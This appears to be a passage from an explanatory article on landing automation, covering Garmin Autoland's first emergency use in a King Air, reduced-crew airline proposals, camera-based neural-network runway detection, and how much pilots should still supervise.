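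Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes a statement from Garmin confirming the landing. The FAA also said the system had activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

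An aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and its Autoland system engaged automatically. The system announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but both pilots were conscious. The operator told the aviation news service The Air Current that the pilots put on their oxygen masks, chose to leave Autoland engaged and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* quotes the operator calling the decision a "conservative judgment".

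The safety case did not cover that choice well. According to The Air Current, Garmin and the FAA assumed that nobody aboard could fly, which allowed lower reliability standards than for automatic landing systems on airliners. An invented example shows why lower standards are reasonable under that assumption. Suppose the system fails on one landing in 1,000. If the pilots are unconscious and would certainly crash without it, the system saves 999 flights out of 1,000. But if the pilots are well and would crash on only one landing in 100,000, leaving the system on makes the landing 100 times more dangerous. The King Air's pilots, who were on oxygen and dealing with an unexpected failure, were somewhere between those cases.

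If the crew is incapacitated, no one on board has to monitor Autoland. Conscious pilots have to judge whether the landing is going well and disconnect the system if it is not. They had little to help them do so, as the flight manual supplement describes the system only in general terms and does not mention that it cannot go around. The pilots also found that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland.

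Garmin says it is learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating. As Autoland becomes familiar, more pilots who are still conscious may also choose to use it. Some pilots have used Cirrus Aircraft's whole-plane parachute when they might have been able to land, and the company credits the parachute with saving 270 lives. If Autoland follows that pattern, Garmin will need to show that it is safe enough for pilots who still have an alternative, and tell them what to watch for.

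### Fewer people at the controls

Manufacturers have also proposed reducing the number of airline pilots on duty. In "extended minimum crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for landing. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

EASA commissioned a study of extended minimum crew operations and single-pilot operations. In 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that extended minimum crew operations would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Its concerns included fatigue, incapacitation and the loss of cross-checking. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes the agency as calling single-pilot operations "not foreseeable in the next decade".

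The first proposal would leave both pilots with their present jobs after touchdown, although one might have woken up recently. The second would remove the pilot monitoring. That might do less harm than it seems in failures where both pilots would have made the same mistake, but the first officers at LaGuardia and at Midway in 2005 each noticed a problem with reverse thrust that the captain had missed. A replacement for the second pilot would have to catch such errors as well as make the callouts.

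Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot that would stay on from taxi to landing in the Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop. A pilot would supervise it from on board at first and later from the ground. The company told The Air Current that it was designing the system for routine use, and to meet or exceed the safety standards for small aeroplanes and existing automatic landing systems. Much of its work involves showing the pilot the aircraft's status clearly. This will be especially important for a remote pilot, who cannot feel weak braking and must get every cue from a screen.

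### Finding the runway with a neural network

An automatic landing system that uses cameras would not depend on a localiser beam, so a departing aircraft could not disturb it as one did at Munich. Airbus demonstrated automatic landings using image recognition in a test programme that ended in 2020. Such systems can use a neural network, software that engineers train on many example images instead of writing rules for what a runway looks like.

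Engineers cannot check a neural network by reading its rules, so they need evidence that it will work on runways and in conditions that were not in its training images. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean used visual landing guidance as the example in a 2020 report on this problem. In later guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and monitor for inputs outside those conditions. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA proposes starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes systems that engineers train and then freeze from those that keep learning in service, whose safety is harder to demonstrate.

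Testing a network on many images is not enough to show that it is reliable, because its mistakes are not independent. Successive images show the same runway through the same rain or glare, so one miss makes the next much more likely, just as two pilots who share a false belief are likely to make the same mistake.

EASA's guidance distinguishes between systems that assist a person, systems that share a task with a person, and systems that act more independently. If a camera system only assists, the pilot still has to compare its guidance with the view outside or other instruments, and go around if they disagree. The safety case then has to show that the pilot can notice the disagreement in time. Expecting the pilot to do so is reasonable for an error 500 feet up on a clear day, but much less so for one just above the runway in fog. Even a perfect runway detector would leave the speedbrakes,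 reversers and brakes to other systems, and someone or something would still have to check them.

### How much should a person still have to do?

A computer does not tire, and it can check the speedbrakes and reversers many times a second without fixating on one lever. In the 511 automatic landings that van Es and colleagues studied, the aircraft touched down sooner and more consistently than when pilots landed by hand. In several of the US overruns, the outcome depended on steps that designers had left to people, such as arming the speedbrakes or selecting reverse.

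Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told The Air Current that automating a whole task is generally safer than dividing it between a person and a machine, because it removes opportunities for misunderstanding. Computers already control jet engines this way successfully. A second automatic way to raise the speedbrakes during the landing roll would have dealt with the failure at Jackson Hole even if neither pilot noticed it.

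The argument for extra computers is weaker when the automation's own rules are the problem, as at Warsaw and São Paulo, because more computers following the same rules would not have helped. A person can sometimes recognise that the aircraft is on the runway, even when the sensors indicate otherwise, and pull a lever.

The more reliable automation becomes, the less practice people get at correcting it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation", because designers leave people the tasks they cannot automate but take away the routine work that would have kept people ready for them. The simulator studies support her argument as it applies to flying an approach. It probably also applies to diagnosing a fault on the runway, though nobody has tested that directly.

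It is more reasonable to rely on pilots to take over during the approach than during the landing roll, because they have more time. A pilot who distrusts an automatic approach at 1,000 feet can go around and work out the problem later. After touchdown, the same pilot may have less than ten seconds to notice a failure, identify it and act, so a backup that works without the pilots would be more useful at that stage.

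Pilots remain accountable even when automation lands the aircraft. The Air Current argues that if the King Air had crashed, people would almost certainly have faulted its pilots for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics says his company is asking what information or capability a person needs to be fairly held accountable for a flight. For an airliner's landing roll, the proposed speedbrake alerts would provide some of that information.
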